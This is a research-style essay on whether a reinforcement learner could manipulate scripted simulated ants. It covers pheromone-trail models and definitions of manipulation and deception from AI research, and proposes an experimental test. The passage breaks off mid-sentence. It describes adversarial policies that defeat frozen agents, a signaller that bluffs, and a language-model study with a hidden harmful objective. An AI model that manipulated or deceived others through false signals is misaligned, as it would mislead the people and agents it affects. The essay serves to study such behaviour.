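# Can a learning agent manipulate a fixed population of rule-based agents into pursuing a different goal?

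## Learning agents, fixed agents and foraging colonies

A multi-agent environment is a world, usually simulated, in which several agents act at once and what happens to each depends partly on what the others do. Examples include road traffic, financial markets, robot teams and ant colonies. In the case considered here, only one agent learns. The others follow fixed rules, and the learner earns reward for something those rules were not meant to produce. A learning agent among a thousand simulated ants, for instance, might earn a point for every ant that walks to a spot with no food. Explaining whether the learner could get the ants to work for it, and how an observer would know, requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning and the biology of social insects.

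### Policies, rewards and agents that do not change

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make good sequences of decisions by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop. An agent receives an observation and passes the information it has to its policy, which returns an action. The environment then returns a new observation, and the loop repeats. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it may be a set of if-then statements or a neural network with millions of weights. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the learner adjusts its policy to maximize the expected sum of those numbers.

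In *ForMIC*, Shaw, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) trained simulated foragers this way. Each forager sees the 11 by 11 squares around it. Its five actions are stepping in one of four directions and joining the queue at a food source or the nest. A forager earns 10 points for collecting or delivering food, loses 0.05 for every step, and loses 1 for trying to join the wrong queue. Over about 24,000 training episodes, the foragers learned from these rewards and penalties to navigate by the chemical trails that food-carrying agents leave.

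Most simulated ants are rule-based agents, which means a person wrote their policy by hand and experience does not change it. In the ant model from *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* (Grüter, Schürch and colleagues, 2012), a forager that has left the nest searches almost entirely by two rules. It compares three squares, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to either side, and walks to the one with the most pheromone. If none has a detectable amount, it steps in a random direction.

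A frozen agent also has a fixed policy, but training produced it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Policies* that in safety-critical systems it is standard to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Shaw and colleagues filled out their teams with what they call non-learning agents, but these are not frozen, because they run the current version of the shared policy, which keeps improving as their teammates train.

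Rule-based and frozen agents look alike to a learner placed among them, since neither kind changes how it responds to a given situation. They differ in how people can find out what the agents are for. Anyone can read a hand-written rule and ask its author what it should achieve. The nearest equivalent for a frozen network is the reward it was trained on, and finding out how it behaves in unfamiliar situations takes experiments.

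### A simulated colony, step by step

Ants in these models coordinate through marks in their surroundings rather than by communicating directly, which biologists call stigmergy. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest without a plan or a leader. As Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, he proposed that a given arrangement of material in the half-built nest triggers a building action, which changes the arrangement and so triggers the next action by whichever termite comes along. Pheromone trails work on the same principle, except that ants respond to scent instead of building material.

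A simulated colony with two pheromones is easy to follow in the version by Aswale, López and colleagues (2022), in *Hacking the Colony*. It has 1,024 ants, one nest and one food source on a flat world that a grid divides into small cells. All the ants start at the nest, facing outward, in a searching state. As an ant walks away it lays "home" pheromone, strongest at first and weaker with every step, according to

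intensity = 1000 · exp(−0.01 · τ)

where τ counts the steps since it left the nest. After 100 steps the marks are down to about 368. The strongest home pheromone therefore lies near the nest, and an ant that heads for stronger marks is heading home. An ant that finds food switches to a returning state. It now follows home pheromone and lays "food" pheromone by the same formula, with τ counting from the food. Searching ants that come across this second trail follow it outward.

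Every seven steps, an ant samples 32 random points within reach and turns toward the one whose cell has the most pheromone of the kind it is seeking, with a random error of up to 18 degrees. If there is no pheromone within reach, it keeps going straight. Each pheromone mark loses one unit of intensity per second.

In Malíčková, Yates and Boďová (2015), *A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones*, the marks also spread sideways, and an ant compares the concentration at the tips of its two antennae and turns toward the stronger side if the relative difference is large enough. Marks add up where trails overlap, whereas in the model of Aswale and colleagues a cell keeps only the stronger of the old mark and the new one, so traffic renews a trail without building it up. According to Malíčková and colleagues, their ants need two pheromones because they have no memory or sight.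 If they laid and followed only one, they would follow the concentration peaks they had just made and mill around in place.

### How a small push grows

An ant that returns with food marks its route with scent, the scent attracts more ants, and they mark the route again. This positive feedback lets a colony choose between options that no single ant has compared. *The biological principles of swarm intelligence* (Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz, 2007) describes the classic demonstration, in which Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his collaborators connected a nest to a food source with a bridge that had two equally long branches. At first the ants chose between the branches at random. Then a few more happened to take one branch, its scent grew stronger, and soon most of the ants were using it. Each branch ended up with most of the traffic in about half of the runs.

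Modellers usually describe the choice at such a fork with a formula. If the branches carry L and R units of pheromone, an ant goes left with probability

P(left) = (h + L)^a / [(h + L)^a + (h + R)^a]

Here h sets how much scent it takes before the ants respond, and a sets how sharply they respond. Suppose h is 5, the left branch has 30 units of scent and the right has 20, so the left holds 60 per cent of the total. With a = 1, the next ant goes left with probability 0.58, which is less than the left branch's share, so on average new scent pulls the branches back toward equality. With a = 2, the probability is 0.66, and the lead widens. A colony settles on one branch only if a is greater than 1. Even then, a small lead grows only once the branches carry enough scent, which for a = 2 means more than h units each.

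The same arithmetic makes a colony open to influence. A mark does not record who laid it, and the ants in Aswale and colleagues' work cannot tell a misleading trail from a genuine one. Ten extra units have very little effect on a branch that already carries thousands, but if they are added early, when the branches are nearly level, they can determine where most of the colony goes. The ants then maintain the trail themselves.

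Both experiments and simulations suggest that early leads last. Grüter and colleagues gave colonies of the black garden ant two identical feeders with plenty of room at each. In 11 of 12 trials, the feeder with more ants after five minutes was also the busier one over the full two hours. The experimenters did not create those early leads, so some lasting difference between the two sides could have produced both the lead and the final result. Malíčková and colleagues removed that doubt in simulation, where they placed two equal food sources at a right angle as seen from the nest. The simulated ants kept up a trail to one source and almost never to both, even when the run began with scent leading to each, and either source was equally likely to get the trail.

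In the uncrowded trials of Grüter and colleagues, the favoured feeder drew only 62 or 63 per cent of the ants. The bias vanished when each feeder had a single feeding hole, because ants that found no room left and many reached the other feeder. Crowding also affected whether colonies switched to a new feeder. The researchers added a second feeder, with three times as many holes, 15 minutes after the first. Colonies moved most of their foragers to it within about ten minutes if the first feeder was cramped, but stayed at the first if it was roomy.

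I'Anson Price, Grüter and colleagues (2016), in *Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants*, offered identical feeders to 20 colonies of Pharaoh ants and found a clear preference for one feeder in only 7 of 20 trials with weak sugar solution, 9 with medium and 4 with strong. The layout of the food also matters. When it was on opposite sides of the nest, the simulated ants of Malíčková and colleagues usually kept both trails going. The one-pheromone model in Hartman, Ryan and Karamched (2024), *Walk this way*, forms trails to several sources at once. A colony tips easily toward one source only under particular rules and settings, so an experimenter cannot assume that it will.

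### When every other policy is fixed

A world with several decision-makers is formally a game. At each moment it is in some state s, every agent picks an action, and a transition function T gives the probabilities of the next state. What makes games hard for a learner is usually that the other players adapt. If they do not, the game collapses into something much simpler. Write a for the learner's action and a_population for what everybody else does. Gleave and colleagues set out the step for two players, and it carries over to a colony:

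T_learner(s, a) = T(s, a, a_population), with a_population drawn from the population's fixed policy in state s

The ants now appear only on the right-hand side, because their behaviour has become part of how the world responds to the learner, like friction or the evaporation of scent. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard one-agent problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's own action. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves this for any number of other agents. The learner's transition probabilities are an average over every combination of actions the others might take, weighted by how likely their policies make each combination. The best policy in the one-agent problem is then the learner's best response to those agents.

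When each branch of the bridge has 20 units of scent, the next ant goes left with probability 0.50. If the learner first drops 10 units on the left, the probability rises to 0.66. A learner that earns one point for each ant arriving on the left therefore gains 0.16 points on average from that ant, and more later if the ant adds marks of its own. The learner can exploit this without any concept of an ant or theory of what ants want, because it only has to discover that dropping scent on the left tends to precede reward.

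So ordinary reward maximisation is enough, in principle, for a learning agent to exploit any reaction of the population that increases its reward. Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen agent, a simulated humanoid runner that had to get past it. They rewarded the opponent only for winning and gave it no access to the runner's network. The opponent never learned to block, or even to stand up. It collapsed into contorted positions, and observing these positions disrupted the runner's control so badly that the opponent won 86 per cent of the games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent.

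The theorem concerns the best policy, which a training run may never find. In a sumo game, the same method gave win rates of 62 and 45 per cent against two of the three frozen wrestlers, lower than ordinary opponents achieved. A colony could be harder still, since the reward for an early mark may arrive long after the learner made it. The best policy may also be to leave the ants alone, if the learner can earn more reward by carrying food itself than by steering them.

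The reduction also requires the state s to contain everything the population's behaviour depends on. For the colony of Aswale and colleagues, that means the pheromone in every cell and each ant's position, heading, step counter and whether it is searching or returning. Garrido-Merchán shows that the reduction still holds with memory of this kind if the learner can see it. If it cannot, the problem becomes partially observable, and the learner has to infer hidden facts from what it has seen so far.

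*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that any partially observable problem can be built into a single opponent whose policy is fixed but depends on the whole history of play, so a fixed population can still pose a very hard problem. Simulated ants pose a milder one, because an ant remembers little more than its current task and a step count. Most of the colony's information lies on the ground, where a learner with the right sensor can read at least the part nearby. If the other agents keep learning, T_learner drifts during training and the reduction no longer holds.

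### What "a different goal" could mean

The ants in these models have no goals of their own. Grüter and colleagues write that objectives play no important part in their model. People ascribe a goal to such a colony when they say it is trying to bring food home. Food at the nest is the outcome that the rules were designed to produce or, in real ants, that natural selection favoured. Saying that a learner made the colony pursue a different goal could therefore mean any of three things.

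Pursuing a different goal could mean that the agents' rules have changed, so that ants which used to turn toward food scent now turn away from it. Somebody with access to the code could make that change, but a learner among a fixed population cannot, because every ant runs the same policy after the experiment as before. Ants do switch from searching to returning, which may look like a change of purpose, but the switch is part of the policy. Persuasion, in the sense of a lasting change in what somebody wants, also has no counterpart in this setting.

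Pursuing a different goal could also mean that the old rules now produce behaviour that serves another end. Insects are a familiar example of how the same rule can produce very different behaviour. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a 1978 experiment by a biologist named Smith on a solitary wasp that builds a curved mud funnel over its nest hole in five fixed stages, with each finished stage acting as the cue for the next. After the third stage, Smith made a round hole in the neck of the funnel. The wasp inspected the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. It was following its usual rule, because a round hole is the cue for starting a funnel. The extra funnel served nobody's purpose, so the case shows only that a fixed rule can be made to produce different behaviour. A manipulating learner would also need the new behaviour to bring about what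 the learner is rewarded for, as when ants follow its marks to the spot it has chosen and maintain the trail on their own.

"Pursuing a different goal" could also mean only that the outcome is different. If a learner carries off half the food before any ant arrives, it changes what the colony achieves, but no ant has responded to it. Each ant applies its usual rule to a smaller pile. Weighing the food at the nest can't distinguish this case from one where the ants have gone to the learner's spot, because the amount drops in both.

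## Deciding what will count as manipulation

The experimenter needs a definition to tell those two cases apart, and has to fix it before training starts, because almost any result fits some sense of the word "manipulate". AI researchers, philosophers and biologists have proposed definitions, mostly for targets more complicated than a simulated ant. In one example that shows where these definitions differ, a learner earns a point for every ant that reaches a bare patch of ground. It lays food pheromone between the nest and the patch, strongest at the patch, as an ant carrying food back from there would. A searching ant meets the scent, follows it to the patch and finds no food.

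### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares definitions along four axes: whether a system has an incentive to influence its target, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence is harmful. The paper is mainly about recommender systems and chatbots that influence people. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes a definition based on incentive, intent and covertness that also covers any "other agent", so this approach does not automatically exclude ants.

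A system has an incentive to influence something if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose nodes stand for the system's decisions, features of the world, and rewards. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an "instrumental control incentive" for such diagrams and prove that a diagram allows one for a feature X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. The false trail has such a path, because where the learner lays scent affects the ant's next turn, which affects whether the ant arrives and the learner scores.

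The path shows only that such an incentive is possible. For the incentive to exist in a particular set-up, this has to hold under every optimal policy:

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

U is the reward, and the right-hand side is an optimal learner's expected reward. On the left, everything follows from the learner's best decision except X, which takes the value it would have had under some other decision d.

Suppose the learner earns a point for each crumb that reaches a spot on the left branch of a fork, whoever carries it. Its best strategy is to carry one crumb there itself and drop 10 units of scent on the left branch. Ten ants then reach the fork, each carrying a crumb. Both branches started with 20 units of scent, and for simplicity these ants lay none of their own. With h = 5 and a = 2 in the branch formula, each ant goes left with probability 0.66, so the learner expects 7.6 points. If the learner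 still carried its crumb but the ants chose as they would have without its scent, it would expect 6. The difference of 1.6 points is the natural indirect effect, the part of the learner's influence that runs through the ants' choices. Without the learner, 5 crumbs would arrive on average, so its total effect is 2.6 points and mediation is about 62 per cent.

Everitt and colleagues prove their theorems for a single decision, which is enough here because choosing a whole policy for a Markov decision process counts as one decision. They warn that the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and that whoever draws it must know what causes what. In a simulation, the experimenter knows this because they wrote the rules. A system can also have an incentive to manipulate without doing so, since it may never learn to act on that incentive. Carroll and colleagues add that an untrained system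 with random weights could manipulate somebody, though this is very improbable.

Intent is harder to measure. Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. This excludes accidents. A learner that is still trying random actions may once lay scent toward the patch and score, but that is no evidence of what it has learned. United States law requires intent for market manipulation, while United Kingdom law does not. The US ban on spoofing, for example, covers orders that a trader means to cancel.

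*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a criterion that refers only to behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be content to switch to another policy once that outcome was certain anyway. The paper's example is a war game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees the move decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for making the move that suits its type, which for a weak signaller is retreating. If a weak signaller retreats, the opponent attacks and the signaller gets 1 point. If it defends, the opponent takes it for strong and doesn't attack, so it gets 2 points by bluffing. But if the opponent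 were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points, so by this criterion it bluffs in order to prevent the attack.

The same reasoning applies to the false trail. If the ants would walk to the patch whatever the learner did, and laying scent reduced the learner's reward at all, an optimal learner would stop laying it. So we can conclude, without a theory of what goes on inside the learner, that it lays scent to bring the ants.

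Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It separates manipulation from persuasion, where people know about the attempt and accept it, and from coercion, where they know and do not accept it. Awareness can make people much harder to influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 participants seek advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some participants saw notices during the conversation that explained the model's tactics and incentives, and their beliefs moved 78 per cent less toward the model's objective than those of participants who saw no notices.

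An ant is equally unaware of a learner that misleads it, helps it or walks past it, so covertness cannot distinguish these cases. The nearest equivalent to a test for covertness would be to give the ants a way to tell who laid a mark and see whether the trick still works. Even for people, Franklin and colleagues regard covertness as only a useful proxy, because someone can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it.

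Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual definition of harm, on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. This is hard to apply to people because nobody can observe how a user's opinions would have developed without a recommender system, and people disagree about which changes are for the worse. In a simulation, the experimenter can easily make the comparison by running the same colony again without the learner. The experimenter still has to decide what "worse off" means for a colony, and the natural measure is how well it achieves its ascribed goal. The false trail does harm in this sense if less food reaches the nest because ants are walking to the patch.

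### Reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers usually start from human cases such as guilt trips, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their accounts into three rough groups: manipulation as bypassing the target's reason, as trickery, and as pressure.

The false trail cannot bypass an ant's reason, because the ant has none. A more recent proposal by Massimo Renzo comes closer to fitting this case. On his account, a manipulator exploits people's capacity to respond to reasons, rather than bypassing it, so that their own deliberation serves the manipulator's ends. Replacing "capacity to respond to reasons" with "rule for finding food" would make this a good description of the ant, but it would no longer be an account of reasoning agents, which is what Renzo set out to give.

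Pressure also fits badly, because it means attaching a penalty to refusal that falls short of coercion, as nagging does, and an ant faces no penalty for leaving the trail. Trickery is the most natural description. On trickery accounts, the manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or misplaced attention. The ant might loosely be said to think there is food ahead.

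Whether the ant thinks so depends on the definition of belief, which Sahbane and colleagues again base on behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would if it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. In the war game, the opponent believes that a bluffing signaller is strong, because it holds off as it would from a strong signaller and would have attacked one it saw to be weak. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the proposition is false, and the other agent believes it but the deceiver does not.

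For the ant, the proposition would be that food lies at the end of the trail. The ant acts as one would expect if it had observed food there. But its rule has no input for food at a distance, so there is no fact about what it would do if it observed that the far end was empty. Someone could add such an input, but the ant's response would then be a fact about the new rule. The learner is easier to assess. If it would lay the same trail whether or not the patch held food, it does not believe, in this sense, that food is there.

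The definition also applies only to agents. Sahbane and colleagues use the definition of an agent from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A mouse that turns right because the cheese is usually there is an agent if it would learn to turn left were the cheese usually on the left. A thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues point out, however, that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, scripted ants would keep following food trails that began to lead away from food, whereas their programmer would have written a different rule.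 An ant by itself therefore has no beliefs that a learner could make false.

Philosophers also distinguish between manipulating a person and manipulating a situation. In an example by Joel Rudinow, a malingerer pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. He has manipulated the officer, but only the situation of the psychiatrist. Stigmergy blurs this distinction, because ants inform one another by altering the ground. Some human cases blur it too, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of Iago, who manipulates Othello by dropping a handkerchief in the right place. So a learner that acts only on the ground may still be manipulating the ants.

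### Signals and parasites

Biologists' accounts of manipulation do not require the target to reason. From the late 1970s, John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued that animals signal to influence others, and that informing them is incidental. An animal that attends closely to others can predict what they will do, but its attention also gives a would-be manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system" (Krebs and Dawkins, 1984, *Animal signals*). Natural selection limits this manipulation because receivers that lose by responding leave fewer offspring, so a response to a signal should last only if it benefits the receiver on average. Following food scent benefits an ant on average, though following the false trail does not. This limit does not apply to a fixed population, which cannot evolve resistance.

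An infected animal may behave oddly without any benefit to the parasite, which makes it hard to tell manipulation from side effects. A checklist from 1995 gives four criteria for calling a change in a host's behaviour an adaptation. The change should be complex, show signs of design for a purpose, and raise the fitness of the parasite or the host. The case is stronger if the change has also evolved independently in several lineages. Few examples known at the time met more than two of the criteria, and most were simple increases or decreases in something the host already did.

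A better example was reported in November 2025. Newly mated queens of two ant species, *Lasius orientalis* and *L. umbratus*, take over the nests of related species by getting the workers to kill their own mother. According to Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide*, the intruder first spends time among the workers and picks up their smell. She then sprays the resident queen with fluid from her own abdomen, probably formic acid, and the workers attack their queen until she is dead. One queen died within half a day, after two sprays. Another received 16 sprays in 20 hours and died four days later. Once the queen is dead, the intruder can lay her own eggs and live off the workers' labour.

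In the Myrmecological News Blog's *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026), Keizo Takasuka, one of the researchers, explains that the two species became parasites separately, so the trick must have evolved twice. The sequence is also complex and looks purposeful. Its benefit to the intruder is less certain, since workers that accept a new queen may still not raise her young. Takasuka thinks the spray makes the workers mistake their mother for a threat. When the study appeared, the team had not yet tested whether synthetic formic acid alone would trigger the attack.

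Two comparisons show what makes this manipulation. *L. reginae*, a relative of *L. umbratus*, also removes the host queen, but it throttles her itself, so the workers do none of the killing. The second comparison involves no parasite. Giehr and Heinze (2021), in *Queen execution in a monogynous ant*, saw workers drive out and kill queens shortly after hibernation. Their colonies lost workers and brood, but the surviving workers eventually gained by producing sons. Seeing workers kill a queen is therefore not enough to tell whose interests the killing serves.

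The false trail fits the biological sense of manipulation well. The ants' own response to scent brings them to the patch, the learner gains, and the colony loses.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object to the word "manipulation". Manipulation ordinarily contrasts with rational persuasion, and that contrast only makes sense if someone could have reasoned with the target. Nobody can reason with an ant that compares the scent on three squares. Since there is no more respectful way to influence the ant, the sceptic sees nothing special in influencing it with scent.

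The formal result for fixed populations seems to support the sceptic's view, since it treats the ants as part of the learner's environment. Dropping scent to bring an ant to the left is then like opening a valve to bring water to the left. The sceptic can agree that the learner manipulates the ants in the sense that a pilot manipulates a plane's controls, but in that sense every learner that earns a reward manipulates something, so we would learn nothing new from the experiment.

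The difficulty is greater on Shlomo Cohen's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that to call an influence manipulation is to see it through the metaphor of operating a person as a mechanism. A scripted ant is literally a mechanism, so the metaphor doesn't apply to it.

The sceptic will also not accept the colony's goal as evidence. The programmer wanted food at the nest, and a simulated ant loses nothing when it walks to a bare patch. Someone who holds a warm lamp beside a thermostat makes the room colder by controlling the heating indirectly, and it would be odd to say that they have given the thermostat a new goal. On this view, the learner that uses a false trail has likewise learned to control part of its environment, and calling this manipulation adds nothing.

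The reply begins with how scent differs from a push. A push would move a pebble as well as an ant, but scent moves an ant only because the ant has a rule for following it. The programmer wrote that rule because trails normally lead to food, and in real ants natural selection did the equivalent. The scent's function is therefore to lead ants to food, and the learner succeeds by laying scent where it doesn't do that. In an experiment where someone rewrites the ants to ignore scent, the learner's trail stops working but its pushes still work.

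A defender of the reply should accept that the lamp and the thermostat fit this description too. Kenton and colleagues note that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that creates it. The lamp makes the room cold through a sensor that somebody installed to keep it warm. Smashing the heater would also make the room cold, but without using the sensor.

This reply does not show that an ant has beliefs or desires, that misleading it wrongs anybody, or that the learner has any notion of an ant, although the word "manipulation" suggests all of this. The sceptic is also still right that the learner is controlling its environment, because a fixed population is part of that environment. And a function depends on a history that the ants' rules do not record. Two colonies could have identical rules, written in one case to bring food home and in the other to gather wherever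 there is scent. A false trail would lead both colonies to the same patch but defeat only the first colony's purpose. The experimenter therefore has to state the ascribed goal, which must come from outside the simulation.

Only a morally neutral sense of "manipulation" remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that this sense may suit scientific studies of how organisms affect each other's behaviour.

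### A working test

None of these works provides a test designed for a learner among scripted agents, but parts of them can be combined into one. The combined test has four conditions for manipulation and a fifth for deception.

*Redirection* requires the population's behaviour to start serving the learner's objective. This requirement corresponds to the incentive in AI research and to the parasite's gain in fitness. A colony that wanders aimlessly and starves counts as disrupted rather than redirected.

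*Mediation* requires that a substantial share of the learner's effect pass through the population's perception and decision rules. This share is the natural indirect effect from the crumbs example divided by the total effect. None of the definitions gives a threshold, so the experimenter should choose one in advance.

*Target dependence* replaces intent. It means that if the learner is given a different objective, the population's behaviour should shift to match. Kenton and colleagues argue that a system counts as trying to influence something systematically only if it would adapt in this way. By their definition, a trained policy that has stopped learning is generally no longer an agent, so the experimenter normally has to retrain the learner with the new objective.

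*Cost* means that the population does worse at its ascribed goal than it would have done without the learner. This is the most disputable condition, because most philosophers accept that people can manipulate someone for that person's own good. But without it, any learner that became a good scout for the colony would count as a manipulator. Sahbane and colleagues had similar difficulty separating harmful from helpful influence when they tried a training method that removes a signaller's ability to influence the other player's decision. The method stopped the bluffing in the war game. In another game, the signaller could score only by influencing the other player's bet on which of three numbers had come up, whether through honest or misleading reports, so the method left the signaller with nothing to learn.

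The condition for deception is *false signalling*, which means that the learner produces a cue where what the cue normally indicates is absent. This condition keeps the formal definition's requirement of falsehood but drops its requirement that the target believe anything, so "deception" here has only a functional meaning.

The table applies the test to five cases. In the two cases about eating, the learner scores for the food it eats itself. In the other three, it scores for ants that reach a chosen place.

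| What the learner does | Redirection | Mediation | Target dependence | Cost | False signal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats the food before the ants arrive | No | None | No | Yes | No | Competition |
| Blocks one branch so that ants take the other | Yes | Little | Yes | Depends on where the open branch leads | No | Obstruction |
| Frightens ants off the food and eats it | Yes, weakly | High | Yes | Yes | If there is no danger | Manipulation, borderline |
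| Leads ants to better food | Yes | High | Yes | No | No | Guidance |
| Lays a false trail | Yes | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation and deception |

The learner that eats the food first may well have an incentive to influence the ants, because it cannot eat the crumbs they take, but it does not act on that incentive. The ants bring home less food, and they would lose the same crumbs under any other rule.

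Blocking a branch resembles coercion, which Carroll and colleagues describe as cutting a target's acceptable options to one while leaving its ability to decide intact. With the left branch closed, any ant that keeps walking ends up on the right, whatever its rule about scent. The verdict would change if the learner left a gap and the ants turned back because of a rule for avoiding crowds, since their own response would then be the main reason they went right.

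A learner can frighten a population only if the population has a rule for fleeing, so suppose that the ants run from an alarm scent. The learner releases some at the food, the ants scatter, and it eats undisturbed. Their flight serves its objective, and if it scored at a different pile, it would drive the ants away from that one instead. A learner that released alarm scent everywhere, whatever its objective, would only be causing disruption. But even when the flight serves the learner's objective, ants that have left are not working toward anything for the learner, so an experimenter should report that they abandoned the food, not that they adopted a new goal.

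A learner that leads ants to better food meets every criterion for manipulation except harm to the colony, and the lack of harm may be due to where the experimenter placed the learner's reward. If the experimenter moved the reward to bare ground and retrained the learner, the same method might bring the ants there, and the result would then count as manipulation.

The false trail meets every condition, provided that the ants' destination changes with the reward. Suppose a learner always laid its trail to the north-east corner, whatever it was rewarded for. In runs where the bare patch was in that corner, the ants would go there, the nest would run short of food and the learner would score highly. The learner would still fail the target dependence condition, but testing it with only one objective would not reveal this.

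## Building the population and measuring a change of goal

An experimenter can check these conditions only on a particular population, and a careless choice of population or learner can determine the result before training begins. For example, ants that cannot smell will never follow a false trail, and a learner that lays a hundred times as much scent as an ant may lead them almost anywhere, however little it has learned.

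### Scripted ants or frozen networks

The main argument for scripted agents is that an experimenter can work out from their rules what a learner could do to them. For example, in Grüter and colleagues' model, ants walk one square per one-second step. An ant that has fed lays 60 units of pheromone on every square it crosses on its way home. Each square then loses 0.4 per cent of its pheromone per step, and ants can detect anything above 0.05 units. A single mark therefore stays detectable for about 1,770 steps, or just under half an hour.

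Reading the rules also shows what a learner cannot do. In this model, returning ants follow a nest odour that the program lays down once, at the start of the run. A learner that lays food scent could lead outbound ants astray, but it could not make loaded ants deliver food anywhere except the nest, so rewarding it for deliveries elsewhere would set it an impossible task. In the colony of Aswale and colleagues, ants follow pheromone trails both to food and back to the nest, so a learner with both scents could interfere in both directions.

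Frozen agents are closer to the systems that people deploy, but the experimenter knows less about what they respond to. In Gleave and colleagues' experiment, the runner lost control when it saw a contorted opponent, although nobody had designed it to do so. The goal ascribed to a frozen agent is also less certain, because a learner can easily create situations that the agent's training never covered. If the population then fails, the learner may have disrupted its behavior without directing it toward a different goal. It makes sense to start with scripted agents, where the experimenter can trace a surprising result to a particular rule, and then repeat the experiment with frozen ones.

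### The learner's powers and its reward

The learner should be no faster than an ant, lay no more scent than an ant, and have no way to push, kill or trap one. A faster learner could simply beat the ants to the food. The case for equal scent is less obvious, but the numbers from Grüter and colleagues' model bear it out. If something marks a square with 60 units every k steps, the scent there levels off, just after each mark, at

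level = 60 / (1 − 0.996^k)

Their ants live on a T-shaped track with a feeder at each end. Suppose 50 of them are using the left feeder. A full trip takes an ant about 200 steps, including feeding and unloading, so one of them marks the left branch about every four steps. If they all walk the same line, the scent levels off near 3,800 units. A learner walking between the nest and the right-hand end needs 80 steps per round trip. If it marks each square once per trip, its trail reaches only about 220 units, so the ants at the fork follow the stronger scent to the left.

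A learner with twenty times an ant's signal strength would win by pacing up and down, but one with equal strength needs a better strategy, such as marking the right branch before the ants have a trail of their own. So it also matters when the learner enters. In an older experiment that Grüter and colleagues describe, black garden ants could not switch from a poor feeder to a better one that appeared later. A learner that arrives after the ants have settled on a feeder may therefore fail even if it would have succeeded by arriving at the start.

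Some forms of competition are easy to overlook. Several simulated ants can share a square, so none can block the path, but a feeder with one hole has room for only eight. Later arrivals give up and wander at random. Eight learners could therefore close the feeder by staying there, without laying any scent, so the program should not count learners toward this limit. Even then, giving learners and ants equal powers only makes competition a weaker explanation, and ruling it out requires comparisons with sham learners.

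The reward should depend on what the ants do, so that the learner cannot earn it by carrying food itself. For example, the learner could get a point for each ant that reaches a chosen place. The location of that place determines how much the learner's objective conflicts with the ants'. If it is on their usual route, the ants pass it anyway and the learner collects points for doing nothing. Putting it at the end of a bare side branch means that any ant that goes there spends time away from the food. Moving the target in stages from the route to the side branch would show how much conflict the learner can overcome.

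### How strongly the ants respond

The experimenter should also vary how much the ants respond to scent. One simple way is to let each ant follow its rule with probability r and otherwise choose at random. In the earlier example, where 10 extra units of scent raised the chance of an ant going left from 0.50 to 0.66, the chance becomes

P(left) = 0.50 + 0.16 · r

With r at one half, the chance is 0.58. With r at zero, scent has no effect, so anything the learner still gains must come from something other than scent. Intermediate values are realistic too. Sakiyama and Wada (2025), in *Naïve ants reach a food source quicker when encountering returning ants*, cite several studies in which real ants adjusted their response to pheromone depending on conditions and what other ants were doing.

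Ants, however, need the same sense to forage. Raising the detection threshold in Grüter and colleagues' model from 0.05 to 500 units would hide a lone learner's trail and leave the trail of 50 foragers visible. But it would also hide the first successful forager's trail, so collective foraging might never start. The experimenter therefore has to remeasure the colony's intake without a learner at every threshold. Otherwise, the experimenter could blame the learner for a failure that the threshold caused.

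### Does an ant have a goal, and does a colony?

Before saying that a system's goal has changed, one would normally want to know that it had a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposes a practical test, under which people may treat a system as having goals when doing so helps them predict it. He calls this approach the intentional stance.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a small grid containing four coloured balloons and compared two kinds of explanation for its path. A "device" explanation links what is in front of the triangle, together with its last move, to its next move. An "agent" explanation picks a balloon and assumes that the triangle usually takes a shortest route to it. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the two kinds of explanation assign to the observed moves, then, starting from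 even odds,

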